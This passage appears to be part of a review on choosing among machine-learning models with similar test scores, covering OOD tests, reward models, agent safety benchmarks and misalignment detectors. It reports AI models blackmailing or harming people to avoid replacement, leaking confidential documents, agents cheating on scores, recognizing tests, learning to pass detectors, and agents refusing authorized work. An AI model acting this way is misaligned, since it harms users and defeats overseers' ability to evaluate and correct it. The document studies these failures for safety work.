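Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned seven models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on 128 examples from MNLI, the sentence-inference dataset that McCoy and colleagues used. They tested the models on HANS and six other datasets. These are some of the average accuracies over three runs, where guessing would score 50%:

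| Model | MNLI (ID) | SNLI | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 30 billion parameters | 89.0% | 86.8% | 59.3% | 48.6% |
| OLMo2, 32 billion | 87.4% | 81.8% | 61.5% | 66.9% |
| OPT, 13 billion | 87.3% | 83.9% | 57.0% | 48.5% |
| OLMo2, 7 billion | 75.1% | 67.1% | 52.7% | 59.1% |

A developer who chose by MNLI accuracy would pick the largest OPT model. That model is also the most accurate on SNLI, a similar dataset, but it does no better than guessing on PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words and often differ in meaning. The smallest OLMo2 model in the table is 14 points less accurate on MNLI but 10 points more accurate on PAWS. Some of these averages vary by more than 10 points between runs, so small differences between models mean little.

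An obvious remedy is to add one OOD test and choose by that. Boglioni and colleagues checked whether success on one such test predicts success on another, once the ID score has contributed what it can. For each checkpoint $t$ in a training run, they predicted the score on OOD test $d$ from the ID score and kept the error:

$$e_t^d = s_t^{\text{OOD},d} - f^d(s_t^{\text{ID}}), \qquad \rho^{d_1,d_2} = \text{corr}(e^{d_1}, e^{d_2}).$$

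A positive $\rho$ means that checkpoints which do unexpectedly well on one OOD test also tend to do unexpectedly well on the other. The researchers found no consistent pattern: the same two tests could correlate strongly and positively for one model but negatively for another, and the results were no more consistent for larger models. So a checkpoint that does unexpectedly well on one OOD test may have no advantage on the next. The study covers only one kind of task, and the researchers couldn't establish whether the models' pretraining data included the test sets.

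Pretraining checkpoints can differ even more sharply despite stable scores on common datasets. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) built tests that need little compute and in which a superficial pattern gives the wrong answer. In one, the model sees several subtraction and addition problems whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, and then 68 − 60. Continuing the pattern gives 4, but the correct answer is 8. OLMo3-32B scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion tokens (word fragments) of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its accuracy on ten common datasets stayed stable throughout pretraining.

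These swings don't look like ordinary training noise. One further training step barely changed the model's answers, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't eliminate them. The researchers suspect that general and superficial ways of answering compete for limited capacity, and that recent training data affects which one the model uses.

They then used their tests to select two checkpoints, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that did consistently well and one at 4.9 trillion that did poorly, and gave both the same further training. After training on mathematics, the first scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and the second scored 29.8%. After general tuning with some safety data, the first resisted 53% of attacks in which someone writes the opening of a harmful reply for the model to continue, and the second resisted 21%. The earlier checkpoint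 also generalized better than the final one, which a developer would normally use. This is encouraging evidence for selecting with distinguishing cases, but it concerns a few checkpoints from one run. Also, a checkpoint's results on one dataset did not usually predict its results on another dataset built around the same trap well, although prediction improved with model size.

### Reward models with the same accuracy

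Choosing a reward model, a learned stand-in for human preferences, is closer to choosing a goal, because the chosen model becomes the objective for another model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of a language model with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, producing 25 reward models per task and model size. Within each set of 25, the standard deviation of ID accuracy was at most 1.2 percentage points. The three-billion-parameter reward models that judged summaries of Reddit posts had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

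The 25 reward models disagreed much more when they were used to choose among a language model's own answers. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time, both on summaries and on helpful dialogue. The other reward models rated the chosen answer lower than the one that chose it, especially if they had a different pretraining seed. Reinforcement learning against one reward model increased the disagreement, since it moved the language model towards answers which that reward model scored highly. The underspecification described by D'Amour and colleagues therefore affects the training objective as well as the finished model.

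This shift is less favourable to selection than the arbitrary shifts in the Gaussian model of accuracy on the line, because each candidate reward model helps to cause its own shift. The language model learns to exploit that reward model's errors, and a test set of answers collected beforehand contains few answers that reveal those errors.

A developer could combine several reward models instead of choosing one. Eisenstein and colleagues tried this, using methods such as taking the median score or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The combinations did better than single reward models, and combinations whose members had different pretraining seeds did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. They still failed when all the members shared an error. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual consistency and too long when it was for quality, and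 assistants overused formulaic answers.

### Does reward-model accuracy predict the trained policy?

Whether the same limits appear depends on how the developer uses the reward model. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of which ask the reward model to pick the one good answer out of four. They scored 113 reward models on it, then used each to choose the best of 16 answers on seven other tests. The models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with their average results on those tests, so the benchmark is a good way to select reward models for this use.

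Benchmark scores were much less useful for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model against 17 reward models with PPO. The scores helped to identify the poor reward models, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 gave similarly good results. Some high scorers did badly because they were built on a different family of base model than the model being trained, or had learned from a different set of prompts. Choosing the top scorer would therefore improve results little among compatible reward models, and could make them much worse if the top scorer was incompatible. They recommend copying the training recipe of a top-scoring reward model instead of using that model directly.

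Theory gives one reason why accuracy isn't enough. Accuracy depends only on whether the reward model ranks answers correctly, whereas training also depends on how far apart it scores them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

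where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer from the language model $\pi$ before this training, and $r$ is the reward model's score. Suppose the language model gives two answers equally often. If a reward model scores them 0.01 apart, the variance is 0.000025. If another scores them 1 apart, the variance is 0.25, which is 10,000 times as large. The minimum training time is then about 22 times as long with the first reward model, even if it ranks every pair correctly and the second makes mistakes on answers that rarely come up. The variance also depends on the language model, so the best reward model for one may be a poor choice for another.

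That result concerns slow learning, which is a different failure from learning the wrong goal. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adds that accuracy counts all ranking mistakes equally, although some are harmless in training and some help. Its alternative scores weight mistakes by their likely harm. These scores usually predicted the trained model's performance better than accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

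Recent measurements of how well reward model accuracy predicts performance after training vary widely, partly because some benchmarks match the final task more closely than others. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained one language model against each of 17 reward models and measured its cultural awareness. Accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in results, while accuracy on a cultural awareness benchmark explained more than 60%. In *R-Align* (2026), accuracy on one benchmark had a correlation of only 0.366 with performance after training. The correlation may be low partly because the accuracies ranged only from about 73% to 76%. But a second score, which also checked the reasons the reward models gave for their choices, predicted performance better for the same reward models.

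*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a family of reasoning models, reports that a popular benchmark was useful overall for choosing reward models, but that a higher score didn't always lead to a better model. A reward model's weakness to particular tricks mattered more. Training against the seven-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making answers longer, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter one. Length is a proxy goal here, and a reward model's accuracy score doesn't show how strongly a language model will learn to pursue it.

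### From refusing in chat to acting safely

Many current systems are agents, meaning language models that can call tools to send messages, move money or change records. Developers have mostly trained and tested refusal in chat, so tool use is a natural OOD test of whether refusal generalizes.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote matched versions of the same requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. One version was a plain chat message, and another gave the model tools and asked it to use them. Fixed rules marked a tool call as unsafe if, for example, it requested protected data or skipped a required approval. The table covers 384 harmful requests per model:

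| Model | Refused in chat | Made an unsafe call when given tools | Unsafe calls among requests it had refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 11.2% | 9.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |

The last column shows that refusal in chat overstates a model's safety with tools. Choosing between models depends more on how they rank. The two models best at refusing in chat have almost the same refusal rate, but one makes unsafe calls nearly twice as often as the other. The rank correlation between refusing in chat and avoiding unsafe calls is −0.1, although five models are too few for a reliable estimate.

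Command R's apparent lead is also doubtful. It called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools on just 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. Much of its safety may therefore come from rarely using tools, which is the old problem of separating a model's goal from its capability. The ranking with tools also depended on the system prompt. On the last measure, Mistral tied for second place when the prompt was neutral and came fourth when it encouraged tool use.

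*Mind the GAP* (2026), an earlier study with a similar design, found the same kind of gap in every model it tested. It warns that its safety rankings may shift as developers update their models.

*AgentBoundary* (2026) presents each workflow in versions that independently vary whether an action looks risky and whether the agent has permission for it. These two usually go together in such tests. Among the 17 combinations of model and supporting software, those that scored high on safety often did poorly on permitted work. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of unauthorized actions that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of authorized tasks that looked risky. If a developer ranked candidates only by how many unauthorized actions they blocked, an agent that refused everything would get the top score, and it would take authorized tasks to distinguish it from an agent that follows permissions.

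Training can also improve one kind of behaviour while harming another. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes versions of the open model gpt-oss-20b trained with reinforcement learning to follow written constitutions. In one example, all of them refused a harmful request that the original model answered. But on a separate test, between 15.0% and 40.5% of their answers were subtly misaligned, compared with 1.0% for the original. Some of them also forwarded confidential documents to an outside address, which the original declined to do. The researchers found no egregious misalignment on that test, and the leaks are individual examples, so these results don't establish how often such agents would misbehave. Still, a developer has reason to doubt that the candidate with the best refusals is also the best agent.

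### Tests that resemble the training data

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) comes close to a controlled experiment on selection. The researchers made three candidates from one pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. They trained the first on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, the second on the same number about AIs that behave badly, and the third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training, and ended up with similar general capabilities.

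On multiple-choice questions similar to the training documents, the candidate trained on documents depicting good behavior ranked first and the one trained on documents depicting bad behavior ranked last, as expected. The differences were smaller on questions from a textbook, which were slightly further from the training data. The first two candidates scored about the same on five of seven sets of chat tests. On the other two, the first did better on a blackmail scenario and the second on a test of concern for human well-being. The three candidates' averages did not differ significantly on agentic tests, which included impossible coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating.

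The near test therefore ranked the candidates clearly, but choosing the winner would not have given the developer a safer agent. On average, the choice would have done no measurable harm either. The experiment has only one run of each kind, and a different set of documents might have had a more lasting effect.

Kutasov and colleagues studied the more tempting mistake of training on situations like those in the test. They generated thousands of scenarios like those in their tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, where an AI could reach its goal by unethical means. Training on about 30 million tokens of good behaviour in these scenarios reduced the misalignment rate on the tests from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also discussed ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these responses reduced it to about 1%.

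They trained another candidate on only three million tokens of chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Its training data looked quite different from the tests, but it improved on them just as much. It also did better than the others on a broader automated audit. A developer looking only at the original tests would have had no good reason to prefer it to the candidate trained on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios.

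Anthropic's released models followed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on test-like scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on test-like scenarios. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Still, a low score means less when the developer has trained for the test, and two candidates' scores aren't comparable if only one has had that training.

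### Alignment training that generalized

The advice experiment is also good evidence that alignment can extend well beyond the training data. The advice came from ordinary chats, while the tests required the model to act on its own with tools. Kutasov and colleagues got a similar effect with documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, which together reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, they added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to chat-based safety training. The model never needed the tools, but it improved somewhat faster on the agentic tests than it did with chats alone.

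Li, Wichers and colleagues report larger reductions. They tested models acting as a company's email agent that discovers it may be replaced and could do harm to prevent it. They first trained the models on documents explaining how an AI should think about its own replacement, then on simple, single-turn conversations. This training reduced the average rate of harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Training on conversations that included written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%.

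These results suggest that good behaviour on the tuning distribution can carry over. But they mostly concern how to produce a better candidate, and researchers needed OOD tests to identify all the successful methods. The conversations alone did not determine how the two Qwen models would behave as agents. Documents explaining the reasons for the intended behaviour accounted for much of the difference, as they did with cheese.

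One result does support selecting models by a test close to the training data. Kutasov and colleagues trained many models on different mixtures and amounts of constitution documents. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to do better on open-ended questions about values and on the blackmail test. This resembles accuracy on the line. The correlation is across models that received very different amounts of relevant training, so it leaves open whether recall would help choose among models trained on the same amount of the same documents.

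Generalization has also been incomplete in released systems. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

### Choosing training methods by several tests

Large-scale selection makes the choice of test more important. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents propose and try training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each problem, the agents tried to raise a combined score on three to five benchmarks. The researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved on each benchmark,

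$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}},$$

and took the geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. This prevents a method from winning by doing extremely well on one benchmark and nothing on the rest.

For all ten problems, the method with the highest of these scores also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. But when the agents had only one benchmark to improve on, the gains did not carry over to others. On prompt injection, where a model wrongly obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing, the winning method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on its own benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others. In three larger searches on jailbreaks, each using a different benchmark, the winning methods also brought almost no average improvement on the benchmarks that their searches hadn't used.

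Refusing more requests of every kind was an obvious proxy in the jailbreak searches, so Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made models refuse too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the rejected methods achieved 80.1% of the possible improvement and the accepted ones 28.6%. Without that check, the search would have favoured models that refused nearly everything.

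The researchers also tested how well the combined score ranks methods. They took four methods from different positions on the leaderboard for each of two problems and ran 100 audits on each, using Petri, a tool in which one AI model probes another over several turns. Lower audit scores are safer:

| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
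| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The combined score separates bad methods from decent ones very well, but the top method is hardly safer than the middle one. On deception, the difference is well within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues caution that they can't tell from four methods per problem whether the benefit levels off or just grows slowly. Either way, a developer comparing good candidates should expect the ranking to help much less than it does across the whole leaderboard.

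The top score is also probably partly luck, because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy measurements. AI agents exploited this noise in 26 of the 39 cheating attempts that the researchers confirmed, resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score. The way the researchers chose a method for the final audits guards against both luck and overfitting. They picked the leading method that did best on the unseen benchmark and kept the Petri audits out of the selection.

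### When a model recognizes the test

A language model may behave better because it recognizes that it is being tested. This harms selection most when the candidates differ in how readily they recognize tests, because the model that recognizes them best can get the top score without behaving better than the others once deployed.

This possibility complicates some of the results above. OpenAI notes that training on documents about AI alignment might make a model more aware of being tested without making it more aligned. Kutasov and colleagues avoided one version of the problem by using models pretrained before Anthropic published its blackmail scenario, so the models couldn't have read about it. When Chen and colleagues moved to larger models, they measured test recognition and rejected any method that increased it, regardless of its safety score. This prevents them from selecting a bad method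 that scores well because it makes the model better at recognizing tests, provided the measurement detects that recognition.

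## What can distinguish the candidates when the usual test score cannot?

When candidates have nearly equal ID accuracy, a developer needs other evidence about their goals. The developer can test for a suspected proxy, look for inputs on which the candidates disagree, study the networks' internals, or run a separate misalignment detector on the finished models.

### Testing for a suspected proxy

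The simplest approach is to guess a proxy, build distinguishing cases for it and score the candidates on those cases alone, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin. For the two classifiers that get 95% and 5% of distinguishing photographs right, five such photographs are enough. If the developer accepts any model that gets at least three of the five right, each classifier will be judged correctly 99.9% of the time. An ordinary held-out test could need hundreds of thousands of photographs.

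But the developer has to guess the right proxy, and one that nobody expected can go unnoticed in a single score. On Li and colleagues' test set of bracket strings, the counting rule scores 0% and the nesting rule 100%. The 18 models that used only the first bracket scored about 55%, which looks like guessing, because about that share of the test strings begin with a closing bracket. The researchers discovered this third rule only by comparing the models' answers string by string, which showed that these 18 gave nearly identical answers. A developer should therefore keep each candidate's individual answers as well as the total.

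Developers of language models could also try to predict the side effects of training and test for those. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) studied 24 traits, such as sycophancy and power-seeking. They strengthened one trait at a time in three models, using up to four methods per model, and measured how the other traits changed. Few people would have thought to test for some of the changes they found. For example, fine-tuning for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and models trained to claim sentience often became more power-seeking.

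The best predictor of these side effects was how the same fine-tuning affected other models, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Instructing a model to show the trait, which takes very little compute, gave 0.58. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, which saw the test definitions but no results, reached only about 0.35. So a developer who wants to know which proxies to test for should run a small experiment before asking a person or a model for an opinion. Hunter and colleagues still conclude that generalization is hard to predict. They ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so they can't tell how much the side effects vary between seeds.

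Even a good test becomes less informative when the developer keeps selecting with it, partly because some candidates score well by luck. Suppose every candidate would get 50% right in the long run, so that their scores on a 100-case test have a standard error of 5 points. The best of 20 candidates then scores about 59% and the best of 500 about 65%, although none is better than the rest. Testing these top scorers on new cases would reveal this, because they would average about 50%.

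Fresh cases of the same kind don't help if the developer has also changed the training to improve the score. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training and testing shape what AI systems pursue, describes how developers who repeatedly see bad behaviour may end up training on something closely related to their tests. The model could then acquire a separate drive to behave well in evaluations, or get better at recognizing them. The essay suggests that this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model with the near-zero blackmail rate.

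### Labelling the cases where candidates disagree

A developer can find distinguishing cases without naming the proxy if the candidates have learned different things. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train a network to produce such candidates. Their method, DivDis, works as follows on the cow and camel task:

1. The developer collects labelled training photographs, with every cow on grass and every camel on sand, and unlabelled photographs from the new distribution, where some animals stand on the other kind of ground.
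2. They train one network with several heads. A head is a final classifier, and all the heads share the features computed by the rest of the network. Each head has to label the training photographs correctly.
3. During the same training, a penalty discourages the heads from giving related answers on the unlabelled photographs. One head may then come to label the animal and another the landscape.
4. The developer ranks the unlabelled photographs by how strongly the heads disagree, labels a few from the top of the list, and keeps the head that gets most of them right.

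The training objective has a term for each requirement:

$$\sum_{i} L(f_i) \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I(f_i;f_j) \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_{i} R(f_i)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss of each head $f_i$ on the labelled photographs. The second is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled photographs, which measures how much knowing one answer helps predict the other. The third stops a head from lowering the second by giving every unlabelled photograph the same label. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much each penalty counts.

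Lee and colleagues penalize mutual information because rewarding disagreement alone could produce a useless pair of heads that both rely on the landscape, with one always giving the opposite answer to the other. Their mutual information would be 1 bit, the maximum. If half of the unlabelled animals stand on unusual ground, an animal head and a landscape head agree half the time, and their mutual information is zero.

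The main test used Waterbirds without any of the training photographs in which a bird appears on the other kind of background. The bird and the background therefore predict the training labels equally well. The table gives accuracy on the group where each method did worst:

| Method, with two heads or two networks | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two networks trained independently | 34.8% |
| Two independent networks, choosing one by labels from the new distribution | 36.0% |
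| An earlier diversity method by Teney and colleagues | 33.4% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

In the second row, the labels hardly helped, presumably because neither network had learned to rely on the bird. Training twenty ordinary seeds and then choosing carefully among them could fail for the same reason. DivDis did better because its first stage produced a head worth choosing. With only four labels from the new distribution, it also did better than two fine-tuning methods that used 128.

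The method also worked on a natural shift in the Camelyon17 tumour slides, where it reached an OOD accuracy of 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled slides. It was much weaker on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, with a worst-group accuracy of 55.0%. An older method reached 81.1%, but only when the researchers tuned it by accuracy on the worst group, which requires knowing which group each portrait belongs to. It reached 40.6% when they tuned it by average accuracy.

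DivDis depends heavily on the unlabelled data. If no cow in that data stands on sand, the animal head and the landscape head never disagree, so there are no photographs whose labels could distinguish them. If only 10% of the animals stand on unusual ground, the heads agree 90% of the time and their mutual information is 0.53 bits. DivDis penalizes mutual information, so it pushes the heads to disagree on more photographs than the two features do, which could make the animal head worse.

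Two heads might also both learn proxies, such as the landscape and the lighting. More heads would help. On a simple two-dimensional problem, 20 heads covered the whole range of linear classifiers that fit the data, but nobody can check that coverage for a large network. At about the same time, Pagliardini and colleagues developed a related method that trains models one after another to disagree on the new data. Both methods are for classifiers, but an equivalent for agents might search for mazes in which candidates head for different objects, much as minimax-regret training searches for mazes in which an agent does badly.

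A developer can also use the labelling step on candidates they already have. Suppose one photograph in 1,000 is a distinguishing case, and the developer runs the two equally accurate classifiers on 100,000 unlabelled photographs. The classifiers disagree on about 90 of the 100 distinguishing cases. If their ordinary errors are unrelated, they also disagree on about 9,500 ordinary photographs, so fewer than 1% of the disagreements are distinguishing cases. If they disagree on only 0.5% of ordinary photographs, the share rises to about 15%. Searching for disagreements is therefore most efficient among candidates that are very similar apart from their goals. Unlike OODSelect, this search doesn't require labels for the whole OOD dataset first.

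### Evidence from inside the network

Two models that give the same answers may reach them differently, and the difference might be visible before they are tested on inputs where their answers differ. Li and colleagues tried to predict which rule each of their bracket models would follow on the test strings by examining how it processed ordinary strings.

Transformers contain attention heads, components that assign a weight to each symbol the network has read. (They are unrelated to the heads in DivDis.) The researchers looked for attention heads whose weights distinguished positions in a string by whether closing brackets outnumbered opening ones up to that point. The nesting rule, unlike the counting rule, depends on this distinction. A head qualified if it made the distinction on at least 80% of the relevant ID strings.

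Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the test strings, but about a third of the models that followed the rule had no such head. On models held out from the analysis, ranking by the attention heads placed a nesting model above a non-nesting one 85% of the time. Ranking by the training settings alone did so 95% of the time, but this fell to 54%, close to chance, for combinations of settings that weren't used to fit the prediction. For those combinations, ranking by the attention heads was right 73% of the time.

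Training settings can't help in choosing among candidates that differ only in their seeds. The closest test of this situation used 79 models, all trained with the same settings to turn statements into questions. An attention head that concentrates on the main auxiliary verb was found in 59 of them, and 76% of those 59 mostly used the correct grammatical rule. The published figures imply a rate of 67% for all 79 models and 40% for the 20 without the head. Choosing a model with the head would therefore raise the chance of getting the correct rule from 67% to 76%. That is useful, but testing each model on a handful of sentences where the correct rule and its alternative give different answers would show which rule it uses.

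The attention patterns that predicted a rule did not always help the models follow it. When the researchers forced all attention weights in the bracket models to be equal, models with one type of predictive head followed the nesting rule more often than before, so the head had been working against the rule it predicted. A developer could reasonably select models that have this head, but training models to have it might make them follow the rule less often.

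*The Objective Decides* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about which internal signals matter. The study examined twelve models on a task with a spurious shortcut. The feature that stays reliable after the shift could be decoded from the internal activity even of models that relied on the shortcut, so its presence didn't show that a model used it. An intervention that tested whether the feature affected the answer was more informative. By that measure, the six models that used the feature had an OOD accuracy of 100%, and the six that didn't had 14%. The correlation with OOD accuracy was 0.97, though a high correlation is almost guaranteed with two such distinct groups. In the bracket models, by contrast, a pattern that didn't support the rule still predicted it. It seems that researchers have to find out for each task which internal signal is informative, and in both studies they knew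 from the start which feature or rule to look for.

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, propose a score that doesn't require a named proxy. For each class, they extract a circuit, the part of the network that does most of the work of recognizing that class. They do this in two domains, such as photographs and sketches, and measure the similarity $S_{ij}$ between the circuit for class $i$ in one and the circuit for class $j$ in the other. With $c$ classes, the score is

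$$\text{CAS} = \frac{1}{c}\sum_i S_{ii} - \frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}S_{ij}.$$

The score is high when a network recognizes each class in the same way in both domains and keeps different classes apart. Across 48 networks on the PACS dataset, its rank correlation with OOD accuracy was 0.88, compared with 0.58 for the best of three older measures that compare activity instead of circuits.

This is an impressive prediction of OOD accuracy but weaker evidence about goals. If cows stand on grass in every domain, a circuit that detects grass stays the same across domains, and a model that classifies the landscape instead of the animal could score well. OODSelect also found only a small set of PACS examples with an inverse correlation. The 48 networks combine four architectures, four training methods and three kinds of regularization, so they differ far more than twenty networks that differ only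 in their seeds.

Banerjee and colleagues also prove a bound on ranking errors. If two networks' circuit scores differ by $m$ on average, and the difference has standard deviation $\sigma$ across domains, the chance of ranking them wrongly after sampling $M$ domains is at most $\sigma^2/(Mm^2)$. With invented values of 0.05 for $m$ and 0.1 for $\sigma$, the developer would need 80 domains to bring the bound down to 5%, but PACS has only four. The bound covers ranking by circuit score. Extending it to OOD accuracy requires assuming that networks with higher OOD accuracy have higher circuit scores, which the researchers checked on their 48 networks but did not prove.

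The Alignment Research Center (ARC) sets out a more ambitious aim in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* An AI may predict good-looking sensor readings either because things will go well or because someone will tamper with the sensors. ARC hopes to detect when a different mechanism produced the prediction, without having to describe tampering in advance.

Some newer tools translate a large language model's internal activity into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe an activation (the list of numbers that encodes a model's internal state) and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. A description that allows a good reconstruction has to contain much of the activation's information, although the training doesn't directly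 reward it for being true. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. A developer could use the method to compare how readily the candidates recognize tests.

Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on tools of this kind. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that developers may no longer be able to catch problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, because more capable models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic already uses such tools in production monitors, but the team judges that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team had also turned from ambitious reverse-engineering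 to more practical goals.

These tools are better at showing that a candidate is misaligned, meaning that it doesn't have the intended goal, than at showing that it is aligned. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment but adds that "failure to do so tells us little". Suppose, for example, that half the candidates are misaligned, and that a tool flags 30% of these and 1% of the aligned ones. A flagged candidate then has a 97% chance of being misaligned, but an unflagged one has only a 59% chance of being aligned, up from 50% before the test.

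Internal evidence can also suggest which behavioural test to build. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that researchers should use interpretations to predict failures that existing tests miss. In one example, a translation model might choose grammatical gender from a person's profession or from direct evidence of gender. Both explanations were reproducible, and only testing their different predictions on new data could show which was right.

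### Selecting with a detector instead of training against it

A misalignment detector is any test, behavioural or internal, that a finished model can pass or fail. The developer could use it to reject candidates, or train against it by adding a term to the training objective that penalises failure. Matt MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, argues that rejecting candidates is a good idea and that training against the detector is doomed.

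Let $p$ be the share of candidates that are aligned, $a$ the share of aligned candidates that pass, and $m$ the share of misaligned ones that pass. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,m}.$$

If half the candidates are aligned, and the detector passes 90% of the aligned and 30% of the misaligned ones, the probability that a passing candidate is aligned is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. Suppose the developer then trains against the detector, and this teaches misaligned models to pass without changing their goals. If $m$, the share of misaligned candidates that pass, rises to 80%, the probability falls to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%. The detector now passes 85% of candidates, and a passing candidate is only slightly more likely to be aligned than one picked at random.

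It may seem that training new candidates until one passes would have the same effect, since that too is a way of optimizing for a pass. It doesn't if each attempt is independent. A candidate passes 60% of the time and fails 40% of the time, so the chance that attempt $k$ is the first to pass and produces an aligned model is $0.4^{k-1}\times 0.45$. Adding this up over all attempts gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}0.4^{k-1}\times 0.45 = \frac{0.45}{0.6} = 75\%.$$

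Discarding a failed model gives the next one no information about the detector. MacDermott compares this to finding a French speaker by asking passers-by to translate a sentence. But if you first advertise a prize for the translation, people who speak no French will look up the answer.

In MacDermott's example, only 10% of training ideas produce an aligned model, and the detector correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. If the developer rejects models that fail, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Training against the detector instead probably leaves the chance at 10%, but this depends on the assumption that every misaligned model that fails has a close neighbour, with almost the same weights, that is misaligned and passes. MacDermott also concedes that with a base rate of 1% and a detector that passes aligned models only twice as often as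 misaligned ones, selection raises the chance to just 2%.

Independence is a strong assumption too. One reader commented on the essay that alignment might be easy, so that many ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do. In the extreme case, there is a 50% chance that all candidates are aligned and a 50% chance that none are. A developer who keeps trying will eventually get a pass either way, so the final model is aligned only 50% of the time and the detector has not helped. But the number of failures before the pass is informative. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 75% chance of being aligned, while one that passes after a single failure has only a 30% chance. Twenty seeds that share one training recipe may be closer to this case than to twenty independent draws, so a developer should count the failures and be prepared to stop.

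When a model fails, most developers look at what went wrong and change the data or the reward. Such a change might give more models the intended goal, which raises $p$, or it might only teach them to pass, which raises $m$. If $m$ goes from 30% to 80%, the share of aligned candidates has to rise from 50% to about 73% for a passing model to be as likely to be aligned as before. More candidates pass in either case, so the developer can't tell from the pass rate which change occurred. They need a second detector that played no part in the changes and fails in different ways from the first. MacDermott accepts that real validation involves this kind of guided search, but points out that overfitting to a validation set is in practice much less of a problem than overfitting to training data.

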